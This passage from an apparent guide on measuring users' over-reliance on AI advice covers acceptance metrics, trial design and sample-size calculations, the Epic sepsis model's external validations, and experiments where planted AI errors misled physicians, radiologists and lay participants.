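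Blaming the user for all five accepted errors would be unfair. A user who cannot tell the 20 cases the model got right from the 10 it got wrong does best by always following the model, and so accepts all ten errors. In a blog post about a paper written with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman reports that they checked 35 studies that claimed to find biased decisions. Only six had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Before a team blames users for over-reliance, it should check that they could have recognized the output as wrong from the screen or from their own knowledge.

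### Finding out what users would have answered alone

To calculate RAIR and RSR, a team needs the user's answer from before they saw the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first answer. In a product, asking for it takes users' time and changes what the team is measuring, because people who have already thought about a case may be more critical of the advice. A team could ask for a first answer in one case out of 20 and treat the result as an optimistic estimate of how users behave in the other 19.

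A team can also compare users with a group that gets no advice from the model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this case by case. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the model about a case, but only 25% of people with advice do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 15 percentage points, or about 38%. Averaging these percentage reductions separately over correct and incorrect outputs gives two acceptance rates for the group, not for individual users.

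Over-reliance can look worse than it is if a team doesn't compare users who see a feature's suggestions with users who don't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen part of the consultations, the doctors saw diagnoses suggested by an AI assistant. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background and the doctors saw nothing. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who did not see it gave that diagnosis in 38.8% of cases, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most the remaining 17 points, and that difference could be due to chance (p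 = 0.09). The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 62.3% of those without. One of the authors is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

The team also needs to know which answers were right. It can wait for the outcome, or have users work through past cases whose outcomes it knows. Generated text is harder to score because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, it can be partly correct. The team can give users drafts with known errors, then count the errors they correct and the correct sentences they spoil.

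### A trial with three groups

To find out whether an explanation helps, a team needs to separate its effect from that of the prediction. With the cancellation tool, it could divide account managers at random into three groups:

- Managers in the first group choose whom to phone without the tool, which runs unseen in the background.
- Managers in the second group see which customers the tool marks.
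- Managers in the third group see the same marks with an explanation for each.

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. LinkedIn's two-group trial could measure only the two effects combined. The team should compare all three groups on a result that matters to users and customers, such as how many customers stay. Acceptance is a useful second measure, but the team can track it only in the two groups that see the marks.

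Such trials need to be large. Suppose managers accept 20% of marks without an explanation, and the team wants to detect a rise to 23%. The usual formula for the number of cases per group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the 5% significance level. Here n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 3,000 cases in each group and 9,000 in all. Detecting a rise to 21.5% would take about 11,500 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. For a rise to 30%, 290 would be enough.

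The formula assumes independent cases, but one manager's decisions resemble each other, since some managers reject most marks and others accept most. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per manager and ρ measures how alike one manager's decisions are. With 30 cases per manager and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so each group needs about 7,350 cases, or 245 managers instead of 100. Few companies have that many users of one feature. A company with 30 managers can detect only large effects, and may learn more by having each manager judge a few dozen past cases.

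Assigning cases instead of people to the groups would avoid much of this problem, since each manager would work under all three conditions. But a manager who has read 50 explanations may learn that open complaints matter and apply this to customers whose cases come without one. The groups would then become more alike, and the test would underestimate the effect of the explanations.

Users who share cases cause a similar problem. If two managers look after one customer and only one of them sees the mark, the other will probably hear about it. Assigning everyone on a team to the same group prevents this but leaves fewer independent units. Cusacovich and colleagues assigned cases at random but accepted at most one doctor per clinic, so that participants were less likely to discuss the cases. Their statistical model also allowed for differences between doctors and between cases.

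People also pay more attention to things while they are new. If an explanation raises acceptance by 9 points in each of the first two weeks of an eight-week trial and by 1 point in each of the other six, the average is (2 × 9 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 3 points. That may be the effect the team hoped for, but from the third week on the gain is only 1 point. Plotting the difference for each week would show the decline. The effect can also grow over time if users need a few weeks to learn how to read an explanation. In either case the later weeks are a better guide to lasting use, so the trial should continue past the early period.

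### When distrust is justified: the Epic sepsis model

Low adherence can mean that users have judged a feature correctly. For example, the sepsis model that the American health-records company Epic released in 2018 deserved little trust, even though hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

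At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts gave staff no new information, and only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 38 alerts for every patient whom staff might have treated too late. A nurse who stopped responding to these alerts would have appeared to under-rely on the model in the hospital's adherence figures, but might have used the time better with other patients.

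Epic had reported much better performance. The disagreement was largely about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which is not the one that matters to patients. A vendor's accuracy figure can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how much users should trust the feature. In other outside tests of the same model, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

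In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
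|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of marked patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, so distrust that was reasonable in 2019 may now be excessive. But 74–87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The right amount of trust also depends on the hospital. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and still considered 20 a low score would overlook patients at risk. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the test at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

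The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, such as a blood test for bacteria, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The study did not examine whether patients did better.

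According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models as a group performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own reports. If staff ignore a model, the hospital should therefore test it on local patients before training them to trust it.

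### Harm from over-reliance

In several trials since 2025, researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see whether professionals notice them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored about 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free recommendations. About 70% of participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

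In this trial, physicians given flawed advice did worse than physicians given good advice, but part of that gap exists because they missed the help that good advice provides. Because the trial had no group without ChatGPT, it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Experience gives users some protection against trusting a feature too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. A deployed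 system would probably make fewer errors, but users would then have fewer reasons to look for them.

Studies that include a group without AI show more directly that wrong advice can do harm. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, some with access to an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. People with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Confidence rose in both cases. If these effects were the same at any level of assistant accuracy, the assistant would improve results overall as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 / 40). An assistant that was right half the time would add 5 points on average. Users can therefore rely too much on a mostly reliable tool and still get better results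 overall, so a team that looks only at the average won't detect the over-reliance.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered six difficult questions about visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 on what appears to be a 100-point scale.

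Participants with AI did a little better when they won or lost 10 cents per answer. They were right 17% of the time, up from 10% without the incentive, and asked the AI for advice less often. But people without AI were right 33% of the time with the same incentive. People also hardly ever declined to answer when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

The size of the damage is a poor guide to ordinary products, because the researchers set out to make the advice wrong. Some newer models often answered most of these questions correctly. But the result suggests that a team could watch how often users leave fields blank and how often they pass cases to a colleague. If either falls after a launch, users may know more, or they may have stopped noticing what they don't know. Their confidence can't show which has happened, since it rises with wrong advice too.

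Both sets of experiments used puzzles or trivia, and good measurements from ordinary office work are harder to find. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations invented by a language model. They also used language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that the yearly number involving over-reliance had grown as AI spread, while their share of all incidents had not fallen over the decade. These reports include only what people notice and publish, so they show that professionals make such mistakes, but not how often.

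In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers solved security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They produced working code more often with Copilot, especially on the harder tasks. But nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition, so Copilot did not cause the insecurity. Many developers did not realise their code was insecure, even though they knew the researchers would assess security. Developers say they trust output they can easily verify, but running code to check that it works reveals little about whether an attacker could break it.

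### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations can lead people to accept more of a model's outputs, both right and wrong, as in Bansal's experiment. This is easy to miss because, when the model is mostly right, as in the 100-case example, people who accept more of its outputs will also be right more often.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from a simulated AI. The AI gave one overall assessment, and some participants also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical specifications. The overall assessment was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two parts agreed. Seeing that the parts agreed still made participants follow the advice more often, while seeing that they disagreed did not change their decisions. Written explanations made decisions more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues attribute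 this to people accepting more of the advice, not to their getting better at spotting errors.

Participants reasonably took agreement as a good sign, since two sources that agree are usually more reliable than two that don't. The researchers had deliberately removed this connection. In a real product, the team can check in its own data whether outputs are right more often when the parts agree. Showing the agreement informs users if they are, but otherwise only reassures them. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

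A team can check any explanation by giving users a set of past cases that includes known errors, then comparing how often they accept right and wrong outputs with and without the explanation. The explanation helps users judge outputs if it raises acceptance of right ones and lowers acceptance of wrong ones. If it raises both rates by 10 points, it only persuades users to accept more. A stricter version adds a group whose explanations contain no information about the case, such as "The model compared this customer with many others". If that sentence raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, users are probably responding to being given a reason more than to its content.

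A cue about each case can help people notice errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so their separate effects are unknown, but the average accuracy was the same for all six patients and could not identify the three recommendations with errors. The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

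### More use or more correct results

A company has legitimate reasons to want more use, since it has paid for the feature and users who ignore good outputs lose the benefit. In the 100-case example, more switching raises the number of correct answers from 77 to 79. But a company that sells a product by its usage figures would prefer the design with 97% agreement to the one with 90%, even though users of the second get seven more answers right. Designers can also increase use by making a tool more agreeable and removing every pause. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* argues that uncritical acceptance is then a predictable result of the product, not a failure of the user's willpower.

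Users care about which errors they have to answer for, as well as about getting correct results. More switching reduces the correct outputs they reject from 8 to 2 but increases the wrong outputs they accept from 5 to 9. If a wrong acceptance is c times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the total harm changes from 8 + 5c to 2 + 9c, which is an increase whenever c is above 1.5. An account manager who loses little from a wasted phone call may welcome the change, but an engineer who loses a day to each misrouted bug report would be worse off, even though accuracy has gone up. If users could better tell correct outputs from wrong ones, making 2 wrong rejections and 2 wrong acceptances, the total harm would be lower than in either case for any value of c.

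Before the trial, the team can ask users to estimate c and agree with them not to release a design that makes them accept more wrong outputs than this estimate justifies. If the team sets the limit only after seeing the results, it will be hard to reject a design that raised acceptance.
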